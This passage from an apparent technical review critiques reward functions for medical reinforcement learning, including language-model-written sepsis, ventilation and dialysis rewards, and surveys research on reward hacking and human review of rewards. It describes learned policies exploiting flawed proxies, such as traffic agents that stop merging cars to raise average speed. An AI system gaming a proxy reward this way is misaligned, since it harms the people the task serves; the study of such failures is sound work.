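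The cost contains an error that a reader could find only by comparing the code with the list of treatments. The code assumes four levels for each ventilator setting, but the task has three each for oxygen and tidal volume and two for PEEP, so the cost is too low for all three settings. Correcting this would raise the cost of an oxygen step to 0.083 and make the problem at 80% worse.

The sedation target is easier to criticise. On the RASS, −5 means unrousable, 0 means awake and calm, and +4 means violent. The program sets the target at −2, light sedation, and its reward curve is so narrow that an awake, calm patient gets almost no reward, the same as a patient in a coma. The target may have come from the records of ventilated patients, many of whom were sedated.

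The policy doesn't control sedatives, so it can't raise the health score by sedating patients. But patients often wake up as they recover, and a patient who goes from −2 to 0 loses 0.12 from the score. An algorithm learning from the records could attribute that loss to the gentle ventilator settings that doctors tend to use at that stage.

A quick test with a healthy person's numbers would expose both this error and the PaCO2 error. Someone with a mean blood pressure of 80, a SOFA score of 0, lactate of 1, pH of 7.40, saturation of 98% and PaCO2 of 40 gets 0.78 out of 1 when wide awake and 0.90 under light sedation.

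A reader who knows how hospitals take these measurements could also find smaller faults. pH and PaCO2 normally come from the same blood sample, but the program reduces their weights at different rates as the readings age. After eight hours, pH keeps 51% of its original weight and PaCO2 keeps 37%. A blood pressure reading keeps 61% of its weight after six hours, although blood pressure in intensive care can change within minutes.

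An expert can also see which harms the code leaves out. For example, high pressure at the end of each breath can damage the lungs, but the program has no term for it. The reviewer couldn't add one because none of the 41 recorded features measures that pressure. The penalty for tidal volume is a partial substitute.

### Asthma in a pneumonia model

A well-known medical example involves a model that predicts risk, not a reward. In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, so guessing gives 0.5. Another method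 in the project produced rules that people could read, and one of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would have denied them the care that was saving them. The team could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks contained, so it went ahead only with models that people could read.

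In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* with a more accurate kind of readable model. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. Of all 14,199 patients, 10.9% died. The model adds up 56 terms, 46 for single patient features and 10 for pairs of features, and a reader can view each term as a graph. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than those of the four other methods compared, including logistic regression at 0.843.

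The asthma term appeared again, and an expert could delete it or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. The graphs also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the predicted risk, two patterns the 1990s project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early, aggressive care explains these too, and they recommend investigating before anyone edits those terms.

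Some odd-looking terms reflected how hospitals keep records. The recorded heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients and never between 40 and 120. Apparently staff had entered 0 whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. A doctor who didn't know this would reject the term "a heart rate of 0 means low risk", even though it worked.

This case supports expert review, although the modellers were the first to question the asthma rule. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody needs medical training to do that. The modellers asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting, and the doctors worked out that the pattern was probably real and why. The team realized from that explanation that the rule would be dangerous.

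Whether the asthma term is an error also depends on how people use the model. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who only want to know who is likely to die, but needs repair before it guides treatment. A reviewer of reward code would similarly need to know what the numbers will be used for.

The link to rewards is fairly close, since earlier sepsis studies described by Xu and colleagues used a model's predicted odds of death as the reward. If such a reward is based on changes in predicted risk, the asthma error nearly disappears, because a patient's history of asthma doesn't change from hour to hour. An error in how the records treat missing tests would remain, and could make the reward rise or fall simply because a doctor ordered a blood test.

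The pneumonia case doesn't include a count of the faulty terms the readers missed, so we can't use it to calculate the sensitivity of expert review. But it shows that some faults can go unnoticed for a long time, even in readable models.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues were more systematic. They used 19 published papers about self-driving cars, 10 of which they examined in detail, to develop eight "sanity checks", including the comparison of a crash with a parked car. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

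| What the check looks for | Result or example |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping: the reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers paid for a way of driving, and 2 more arguably did |
| Wrong order: the reward prefers a trip that everyone agrees is worse | 7 of 9 rewards preferred the crash |
| Wrong risk tolerance: the reward accepts too many crashes | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes: trained policies behave badly because the reward encourages it | No blatant cases; one racing car stayed in the middle of the track when another line was faster |
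| Missing outcomes | Example: leaving out passenger comfort allows jerky driving |
| Outcomes counted twice | Example: separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Tuning by trial and error | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

Reviewers can easily spot code that scores how a car drives rather than the result, but they can just as easily excuse it. One reward function subtracted points for changing lanes, which sounds cautious but also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. A medical reviewer could ask of each line whether it rewards a result that patients need or a habit that usually leads to one.

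The check on risk needs a short calculation. One of the papers trained a car to cross an intersection with a reward of +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a collision happens halfway across. The car has 20 seconds before time runs out. The returns, without discounting, are:

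- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- collision: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- staying still: −100 × 0.01 = −1

If p is the chance of success, the reward is indifferent between driving and staying still when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on nearly one crossing in six. A crossing is only about 20 metres long, so this works out at one collision every 110 metres.

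A road safety expert who read only the collision penalty of −10 could not tell how large it needs to be. The penalty would have to be about 18,000 for the reward to stop favouring driving once the car crashes more than once in 10,000 crossings. The error is hard to see in the code because the penalty has the right sign and is ten times the size of the reward for success.

An expert can see missing outcomes, double counting and rewards for technique by reading the reward code with these errors in mind. The ventilation program, for example, counts blood pressure twice, once in its own term and once as part of SOFA. The checks on order and risk need arithmetic, and the check for loopholes normally starts from the behaviour of a trained policy.

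Reading also works only if the description is complete. Just one of the 10 papers fully specified its reward, discount factor, time-step length and the conditions that end a trip. Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for the missing details. Knox and colleagues are specialists in reinforcement learning and driving, so their success doesn't show that a clinician could do the same.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looked for a general method of validating driving rewards and found only these eight checks. It describes them as hard to do by hand and says that searching manually for unintentionally encouraged behaviour, for example, is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. It suggests starting with software that generates critical traffic scenarios automatically.

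## Errors that appear only when the reward is calculated or maximised

Some lines of reward code are medically sound but still cause errors, because their effect depends on the range of the data, on the other lines, or on how long the patient stays. Besides the ventilation program, Xu and colleagues print one for sepsis and one for dialysis, and both contain errors of this kind. They call these programs samples, so the final policies may have been trained with different ones.

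Like the ventilation program, the sepsis and dialysis programs don't run as printed. The sepsis program is missing the same rescaling function, and it adds a quantity called `competence_component` that it never calculates. The dialysis program multiplies by a `base_potential` that is never defined. The figures below are again hand calculations from the printed formulas, not results that Xu and colleagues report. The calculations use the same rescaling from 0 to 1, set `competence_component` to zero, and replace `base_potential` with the average score of the dialysis program's seven readings.

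### Scores that hardly move

Doctors watch urine output in sepsis because failing kidneys produce little or none. The sepsis program gives the full score for 40 ml an hour or more, and a comment beside the line describes a "steep decay below threshold". A clinician would have no reason to object. Below the threshold, the score is

S = exp(−5 × (threshold − x) / threshold)

where x is the rescaled urine output. The recorded values run from −3,000 to 4,400 ml. (The negative ones probably come from bladder irrigation, where staff subtract the fluid they put in.) On that scale, 40 ml becomes 0.411 and 0 ml becomes 0.405, which are almost the same number. A patient who produces no urine at all therefore scores 0.94 out of 1. To halve the score, urine output would have to fall to about −380 ml.

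If the lowest recorded value had been 0, the same line would have given no urine a score of 0.007. The error comes entirely from a few odd records, not from the medicine or the formula. A reviewer could find the error by putting a zero into the formula, but probably wouldn't think to do so after reading the comment.

The dialysis program has a similar problem with the SOFA score for organ failure. It gives full marks to patients with a SOFA score near 0 and a lower rating as the score rises, with the rate of decay set by a constant called `tau`. The program sets `tau` to 0.1 for urine output and 10 for SOFA. A value of 10 might suit raw SOFA points, but it is far too large for a scale from 0 to 1, so the worst organ failure on record still gets a rating of 0.91. Since SOFA is one of seven equally weighted readings, the difference between the best and worst possible SOFA scores changes the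 health score by only 0.013.

Other targets in the dialysis program don't match their comments. The potassium target is 0.42, with the comment "median 4.2 in range 2.5-9.03 normalized ~0.42". On that range, a potassium of 4.2 normalizes to 0.26. A target of 0.42 corresponds to a potassium of 5.2, which is above the normal range of 3.5 to 5.0 given at the top of the program. The table shows the same check for all five readings that have a bell curve.

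| Reading | Value in the comment | Value the target corresponds to | Score at the comment's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pH | 7.39 | 7.35 | 0.62 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 4.2 | 5.2 | 0.07 |
| Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | 80 | 92 | 0.63 |
| Creatinine | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Heart rate | 91 | 89 | 0.99 |

Only the heart rate matches. For blood pressure, the language model seems to have divided 79.67 by the maximum of 198 without first subtracting the minimum. That mistake does not affect heart rate, because its range starts at 0.

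If the ranges in the comments are right, the potassium line is dangerous because it gives 0.25 to a potassium of 6.0, which would worry any kidney specialist, and only 0.07 to a healthy 4.2. But the ranges may be wrong. If potassium in the data ran from 0 to 10, then 0.42 would mean 4.2 and the code would work as intended. Someone would have to check the data to find out whether the range or the 0.42 is mistaken.

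The creatinine line also mixes units. The program gives the normal range in milligrams per decilitre, but a range of 0.024 to 1.97 for dialysis patients makes sense only in millimoles per litre. On that reading, a person with healthy kidneys scores less than 0.01.

### What the hourly rewards add up to

Both programs reward the change in the health score Φ from one hour to the next. Over three hours, with each reward discounted by its delay and treatment costs left out for now, the rewards are:

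- first hour: γΦ₁ − Φ₀
- second hour: γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁
- third hour: γ³Φ₃ − γ²Φ₂

Every term except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀. Mathematicians call this a *telescoping sum*. Over a stay of T hours, and with the treatment costs C included, the return is

γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀ − (C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … )

The health part of the return therefore depends only on the patient's condition at the start and end.

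The sepsis reward described earlier gave extra points to a patient whose lactate jumped and then drifted down. A telescoping reward can't do that, because the points gained as lactate falls only cancel those lost when it jumped. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known bugs in reward design to added rewards that lack this form.

It also explains why, under their theorem, adding these rewards to an existing reward doesn't change which policy is best. If a task goes on forever, γᵀ shrinks to zero and the added rewards total −Φ₀, which is the same for every policy. In medR, the health score can affect the choice of policy only because each patient's record ends.

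The sepsis records cover 72 hours, from 24 hours before diagnosis to 48 hours after it. Suppose two patients both start with a health score of 0.4 and end fully well, with a score of 1 before the time decay. One recovers in the first hour and the other stays in shock until the last hour. Both receive a total health reward of −0.23. The patient who recovers early earns 0.58 in the first hour, but then loses 0.80 over the next 71 hours as the time decay shrinks the score.

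Xu and colleagues write that the decay forces a policy to stabilise patients early to maximise the return. Their own proof contradicts this, since it shows that the return doesn't depend on the path to the final state when the length of the stay is fixed. The decay does favour ending the stay sooner, but it doesn't favour early recovery for a patient who remains in the window. A clinician who read the code would probably conclude that it does, because the code includes a reward for improvement and a decay over time.

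### When treatment costs more than recovery is worth

A reader who sees the 48-hour half-life in the sepsis program may not notice that the discount factor shrinks the health score too, which shortens the half-life to about 28 hours. By hour 72, the discount leaves 0.485 of the value and the decay leaves 0.354, so a complete recovery is worth at most

0.485 × 0.354 × 1 = 0.17

The treatment penalty doesn't decay in the same way. Each of the four vasopressor levels adds 0.0625 an hour to it, reduced only by the discount. Before discounting, three hours at the lowest level therefore add about 0.19 to the penalty, which is more than a full recovery at hour 72 can add to the reward. With the discount included, this still holds if the three hours begin by hour 7.

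The imbalance is worse in the printed program, which builds the health score from three equally weighted components. Only one of them measures the patient's condition. The second measures how recent the readings are, and the program never calculates the third. Physiology can therefore add at most a third of 0.17, or 0.057, which is less than the penalty for a single hour at the lowest dose early in the stay.

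For a patient who stays for the full 72 hours, the policy with the highest return gives almost no treatment. It also withholds fluids, because they carry the same penalty as vasopressors. Even in the final hour, when discounting has reduced the penalty for the lowest dose to 0.031, that dose would raise the return only if it improved the average of the six physiological scores by more than half its full range.

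A doctor who looked at each part of the program alone might well approve both the modest penalty for unnecessary drugs and the score that discourages long stays. The conflict appears only when somebody adds up the penalty over hours and compares the total with what remains of the health score at the end.

This may have happened because the sepsis program combин­es parts of different earlier candidates, called "champions" in the code comments. According to the comments, the constants for ageing measurements came from one champion, the treatment penalty from another, and the equal weights from a third. A penalty of 0.0625 may have been reasonable in its original program, where physiology may have counted for more.

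The dialysis program has the same conflict. The penalty for its lowest dose is 0.1 an hour, and doctors usually run this kind of dialysis continuously for days. One day at that dose brings a penalty of 2.1, while the health score can never exceed 1. After 11 hours, the penalty is already larger than any recovery could offset. The code is also written for dose levels from 0 to 3 and reduces anything higher to 3, but the policy in this task sets a flow rate between 0 and 60 ml/kg per hour. If the pipeline passes that rate directly to the reward, rates of 3 and 60 incur the same penalty.

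Xu and colleagues prove that subtracting a penalty of λ for each unit of treatment is equivalent to a standard way of maximising health under a limit on total treatment. Someone solving the limited problem directly would adjust λ until total treatment met the limit. In the printed programs, the language model wrote the value of λ into the code. The proof holds for any λ, so it does not show that this value is sensible.

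### Reading age and the missing multiplication

The second component also has an interaction effect. In medR's equation, the weight for a measurement's age multiplies its score. The sepsis program takes a weighted average, which divides that effect out, and then adds a separate bonus for recent measurements. If all six readings are six hours old, the physiology component is the same as if they were new.

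The bonus falls from 0.33 to 0.12. A new set of tests restores it to 0.33, whatever the results. This adds 0.21 to the health score before the time decay, more than the penalty for three hours of vasopressor at the lowest dose.

The policy can't order tests, and the telescoping sum limits the damage because the gain disappears as the new readings age. Still, patients on vasopressors usually have closer monitoring, so an algorithm that learns from their records might credit the drug with a rise that came from the monitoring. At the end of the stay, the program also scores a critically ill patient with new readings about as highly as a well patient with very old ones.

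### A patient who dies early

The reward code does not specify what happens when a patient dies. If the record and the scoring stop at death, the last health score before it becomes the final one. At hour 10, the decay and the discount together leave 78% of the score. A patient who dies then with a health score of 0.3 gets 0.23 for that score, while a patient who is perfectly well at hour 72 gets at most 0.17. If both had the same health at the start and received no treatment, the patient who died has the higher return.

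Under this program, a score of 0.3 is not too high for a dying patient. The table gives invented readings for two patients, all taken in the past hour.

| Reading | Dying, hour 10 | Score | Well, hour 72 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA score | 15 | 0.22 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Base excess (mmol/L) | −15 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 12 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Urine output (ml in the hour) | 0 | 0.94 | 60 | 1.00 |
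| Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | 45 | 0.25 | 80 | 0.96 |
| Heart rate | 130 | 0.06 | 70 | 0.73 |
| Average | | 0.25 | | 0.90 |
| Health score, with bonus for recent readings | | 0.42 | | 0.63 |
| Value after decay and discount | | 0.33 | | 0.11 |

The averages are in the right order, so a reviewer who compared the two patients hour by hour would be satisfied. The order reverses only when the calculation includes the time of death. The dying patient also gets nearly two-thirds of the physiology score from the urine line, despite producing no urine. The scale error described above worsens the problem with early deaths.

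Setting the health score to zero at death puts these two patients in the right order, but it doesn't fix the ranking for a patient who needs drugs to survive. A patient who receives the lowest vasopressor dose for 72 hours loses 3.2 points in total, so surviving still scores about 3 points less than an untreated death at hour 10. To make up the difference, the penalty for death would have to exceed 3 points at the lowest dose and be about 14 at the highest.

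A programmer could easily make a different repair and set the health score to zero at the end of *every* stay, as designers often do when they add a potential to an existing reward. Here that would remove the whole benefit of recovery, because every patient's health reward would total −Φ₀ and only the treatment costs would differ between policies.

### How the training method can hide the flaw

Xu and colleagues don't report a sepsis policy that never treats anyone. One likely reason is their algorithm, Batch-Constrained Q-Learning (BCQ). It uses the records to estimate how often clinicians chose each action in a given state, excludes the rare actions, and picks the one with the highest expected return from the rest.

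Suppose that, for patients with a given severity of shock, doctors gave no vasopressor in 2% of cases, level 1 in 18%, level 2 in 50%, level 3 in 25% and level 4 in 5%. If BCQ rules out any action chosen less than 30% as often as the most common one, levels 1, 2 and 3 remain. A reward that penalises treatment too heavily will push the policy to level 1. A doctor looking at the results would see slightly low doses and could mistake them for welcome restraint.

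The same reward could produce very different behaviour at a hospital where doctors often wait before starting the drug. If they withheld vasopressors from 20% of such patients, BCQ would allow the policy to do the same, and it probably would. A looser cut-off could have the same effect. The reward would have the same flaw as before, but BCQ would no longer prevent the policy from acting on it. Li and colleagues found the same protection when they trained offline algorithms on plainly wrong rewards.

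The published results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Xu and colleagues trained policies on eight kinds of reward, including one that scores only survival, with no treatment penalty. Among patients who survived, the policies matched the clinicians' vasopressor level 77.6% to 78.6% of the time, whichever reward they used. BCQ may have kept all the policies close to normal practice. Alternatively, most patients may not have been on vasopressors in most hours, in which case even a policy that never gave the drug would usually match the clinicians.

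Xu and colleagues also note that policies trained on the hand-designed rewards tend to give higher doses than medR's, and they count this in medR's favour. The lower doses may be an advantage, but an excessive treatment penalty would produce the same difference. medR's automatic score for efficiency also subtracts the dose, so it may favour programs whose treatment penalty is too large.

### When a substitute reward is safe

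A more general question is how closely a written reward must match what people really want before it is safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a strict answer. They call the written reward the *proxy* and what people want the *true reward*. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

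J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In one published example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy reward that leaves out only the kitchen is still unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower with the owner. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the two rooms.

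Ignoring small differences can cause the same trouble. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy fails, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (2.5 points to the owner) above the kitchen alone. Whether an omission is safe depends on what the other items are worth, so a reviewer could not distinguish the two cases by reading the proxy's code, which is the same in both.

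Skalse and colleagues prove that, if every possible policy is available, including ones that choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exception is a reward that gives every policy the same return.

A policy's average return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so one can picture policies as points on a map and each reward as a slope across it. Unless two rewards slope in exactly the same direction, some change in policy raises the return on one and lowers it on the other. When policies fill an area of the map, such a change is always available. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help, because those policies fill an area too.

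A finite set of policies might include none that lie in the harmful direction. Skalse and colleagues claimed that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for such a set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies don't all lie on one line. With two policies, for example, a second reward that distinguishes them must either rank them the same way as the first or reverse the ranking.

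The 2026 paper also extends the theory to environment models learned from data, such as a simulator built from patient records. It finds a similar impossibility result for large sets of policies, but no matching guarantee for finite sets. Testing a reward on simulated patients can therefore add new exploitable errors.

These theorems don't rule out every imperfect reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts even a trivial disagreement between two policies that no algorithm would find. They stress that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

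*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues that suits medicine better. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. In a hospital, the natural reference policy is what the doctors already do. The test is then whether patients would be worse off under the new policy than under current practice, so trivial disagreements between the proxy and the true reward don't matter. The 2025 paper proves, under its assumptions, that the rewards its method repairs can't be hackable in this sense.

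The printed sepsis program would probably fail that test. The policy that scores highest under the program gives almost no treatment to patients who stay for 72 hours, which is clearly worse than ordinary care for septic shock.

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified when the policy it produces doesn't meet the user's expectations. People can write such a reward because they have wrong beliefs about the system, or because they can't work out what the system will do with it. A doctor may know how to treat septic shock and still fail to foresee that three hours of treatment will earn more reward than recovery.

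### Stronger learners find more of the flaws

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied when such flaws start to affect behaviour. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting covid restrictions, playing an Atari game and giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. They trained policies on each faulty reward and then scored them on the true reward. They also varied the size of the policies' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000 to see what happens as learners become more capable.

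| Task | Fault in the reward | Did the true reward fall with larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Covid | Penalty for harm to health too small | No |
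| Covid | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Atari | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Atari | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, without a sudden change |

The third traffic reward shows how a sudden change can happen. Cars had to join a motorway from a side road, and the reward was the average speed of all cars instead of their average commuting time. Small networks learned to merge the cars smoothly. Larger ones learned to stop the merging cars so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commuting time because the stopped cars never arrived.

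A traffic engineer would probably have approved that reward, and tests with a small network would have supported the decision. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes *phase transitions* and warn that they are hard to predict from the earlier trend. In most of their tasks, the faulty reward was strongly and positively correlated with the true one, yet some of these faulty rewards still led to bad policies.

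Pan and colleagues made all nine rewards faulty on purpose, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often rewards written by language models fail. The insulin case is also debatable. Its faulty reward measured the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and its "true" reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin, but the extra insulin, at $0.32 a unit, cost more than the emergency visits it prevented, at $1,350 each. Many doctors would choose the lower risk and call the faulty reward the right one.

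Pan and colleagues worked with simulators, where a more capable policy can try any action. An offline policy is limited by the treatments in the records, so their range may matter more than the size of the policy's network. But medR's sepsis policies used a very small network, so an acceptable result from them is weak evidence about what a stronger learner would do with the same reward.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies after training. Each detector compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy that a person had checked, and flagged the policy if the actions differed too much. All three detectors they report in detail had an AUC below 60% on at least one of the five tasks (guessing would give 50%). In a hospital, the trusted policy would presumably be the doctors' own practice. BCQ already keeps its policies close to that practice, so such a detector might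 well fail to flag a policy that had learned from a badly flawed reward.

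## What studies show about people who judge rewards by reading

Doctors took part in three recent projects on rewards for intensive care, but none of the teams describes testing whether a doctor can find faults in reward code. The closest experiments tested reinforcement learning researchers on toy tasks, with rewards made of four to eight numbers. These experiments are small, but they give a first idea of how well people read rewards.

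### What clinicians did in three projects

In medR, the language model picks the features and writes a reason for each. Xu and colleagues then checked the features and reasons with clinicians, but their description of the method doesn't mention clinicians reviewing the finished reward programs.

The SOFA score passed even the check on features, although part of the score measures the vasopressor dose. The clinicians may have missed this, or they may have thought the score too useful to drop. Xu and colleagues also suggest that repeating the prompt simulates a vote among several clinicians. This is a weak substitute, because repeated answers from one model probably share the same mistakes.

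Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, describe a ventilation reward that clinicians did much more to shape. IntelliLung is a European project with 15 medical and technical partners. Experienced physicians helped choose the goals, the readings to score and a safe range for each reading. The main goal is to shorten the time on the ventilator, because long ventilation can injure the lungs and weaken the diaphragm. The second is to keep the patient's readings within their safe ranges.

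The reward for each hour is

r = range score − 1 + w · VFD / 30

The range score, from 0 to 1, is the weighted share of seven readings that are within their safe ranges. The −1 penalizes each hour on the ventilator. VFD stands for *ventilator-free days*, the number of the first 30 days (28 in some trials) that a patient spends alive and off the ventilator. A patient who dies on the ventilator gets 0. The engineers set the weight w.

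Some of these ranges can be compared with medR's ventilation program:

| Reading | medR's program | IntelliLung's safe range |
|---|---|---|
| PaCO2 (mmHg) | lower is always better | 28–55 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | higher is always better | 88–96 |
| Blood pH | best near 7.40 | 7.30–7.45 |
| Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | best near 80 | 60–109 |

IntelliLung's program has a lower limit for carbon dioxide and an upper limit for oxygen, so it avoids the two errors that a lung specialist would probably notice first in medR's. We would expect this difference if doctors are good at judging single lines of code, but this wasn't an experiment, and the two teams differed in much more than their use of clinicians.

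The totals are less convincing, because three of the seven readings measure oxygen in the blood and together carry 6 of the 12 points of weight. A healthy person with a saturation of 98% and an oxygen pressure of 95 mmHg is above the range on all three and gets a range score of only 0.5. Those limits make sense for a patient with badly damaged lungs, since a high reading then usually means the ventilator is supplying too much oxygen. But a patient who has recovered may reach 98% on ordinary air, with no extra oxygen to reduce.

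The term for ventilator-free days has a bigger problem. Yousuf and colleagues tried adding it once, at the end of the stay, but found the result very sensitive to w, so they add it every hour instead. They acknowledge that an hourly bonus normally rewards longer stays, but argue that this one doesn't because it shrinks to zero as time on the ventilator approaches the limit.

A hand calculation from the printed formula suggests otherwise. If all of a patient's readings are in range, the range score and the hourly penalty cancel, and only the bonus is left. With a discount factor of 0.99, which the team used for one of its algorithms, the bonus adds up as follows:

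| Days on the ventilator | Total bonus |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7w |
| 3 | 46.4w |
| 7 | 62.5w |
| 14 | 51.5w |
| 28 | 6.7w |

The total reward rises until about the eighth day, so a week on the ventilator earns three times as much as a single day. A patient whose readings are all in range is also the most likely to be ready to come off the ventilator.

The flaw may do little harm, because the hourly penalty counteracts it when some readings are out of range, and because the policy chooses ventilator settings, not when the patient comes off the ventilator. In the team's own check, one algorithm learned lower values for longer episodes (a correlation of −0.33), but a reward based only on mortality did almost as well (−0.31). The new reward showed a clearer gain on the second goal, where the learned values had a correlation of 0.37 with the range score, compared with −0.04 under the mortality reward.

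The lines that needed medical knowledge are better than medR's. The doubtful part is a sum over hours, which the doctors who approved the ranges had no particular reason to work out.

Tan and colleagues measured clinicians' judgement of hospital stays, not of a reward. In their method, a language model reads a patient's discharge summary and scores the stay from 1 (died after a rapid or possibly preventable decline) to 5 (survived with a good recovery). Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries on the same scale.

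| Measure of agreement | Model and clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.910 | 0.917 |
| Rank correlation | 0.923 | 0.931 |
| Within one category | 98.9% | 99.8% |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. This version penalises large disagreements much more than small ones.

The scale makes high agreement fairly easy. Scores of 1 and 2 are for patients who died and 3 to 5 are for survivors, so a rater who reads how the stay ended has only two or three scores left to choose from. Most stays in the whole cohort scored 4 or 5, and a rater who confused those two would still be within one category. Even so, doctors seem to agree closely on how well a stay went, which is encouraging for methods that ask them to rank stays.

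Doctors' ability to check scores for discharge summaries is poor evidence that they could judge reward code. A discharge summary describes one patient in the language doctors use every day, and the reader already knows the outcome. To judge reward code, a doctor has to imagine what a policy would do with it, without a particular patient to consider. This project also had no reward code to read, because its reward is a neural network trained on the scores. The network's rewards had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with those scores, so it must order many stays differently, and a doctor's confirmation of the scores doesn't show that the reward is right.

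### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The nearest thing to a test of reading is the experiment by Muslimani and colleagues in which people chose between two rewards. They ran it to find out whether a number called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* helps people choose. This is the score, described earlier, that counts the pairs of examples an expert and a reward put in the same order. In full, with ties included, it is

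σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the expert.

Suppose a doctor ranks three sepsis stays, with a quick recovery first, a slow recovery on vasopressors second and a death last. The small sepsis program with 15 points added for survival gave these stays 20, 31 and 1. It agrees with the doctor on two pairs and reverses the third, so the coefficient is (2 − 1) / √(3 × 3), or 0.33. A reward that counts only survival gives 15, 15 and −15. It agrees with the doctor on two pairs and ties the third, so the coefficient is 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.82.

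The cruder reward scores much better because a tie lowers the coefficient less than a reversal does. It would still be harder to learn from, since an algorithm may need more than totals in the right order, which is all the coefficient measures.

Using the coefficient in medicine raises a problem that the toy tasks don't have. Muslimani and colleagues prove that adding a change in potential to a reward leaves the coefficient unchanged in a task that goes on forever, but only if the two examples in each pair start from the same conditions. Patients arrive in different conditions, and medR's equation counts the starting health score against the total. A patient who arrives very sick therefore gets a higher total than one who arrives fairly well, even if they end in the same state at the same time. A doctor who looked only at how the stays ended would call them equal, and the program would then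 score lower for a reason unrelated to its medical content. Comparing stays that begin in similar condition would be safer.

The number of examples matters too. On the toy task, scores from 12 examples had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, rising to 0.93 with 25 examples and 0.98 with 100.

### Eleven practitioners and twelve pairs of rewards

The experiment had eleven participants. All had done research in reinforcement learning, and about a quarter had used it in their jobs. The task was again the food-and-water grid. Participants read the rules and took a short quiz, and most also played the game. They then saw 12 recorded runs, with video clips, ranked in what they believed was a domain expert's order of preference.

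After that they chose between pairs of rewards, four pairs in each of three conditions. In the first condition they saw only the two rewards and the ranked runs. In the second they also saw each reward's coefficient. In the third they also saw a chart of where the reward's ranking differed from the expert's. A choice counted as right if agents trained on the chosen reward did better at the task.

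| What participants saw | Right choices | Mental workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, coefficient and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

Given only the rewards, six of the 11 participants did no better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. More time didn't necessarily help, since six people spent longer in this condition than in the others and still chose worse.

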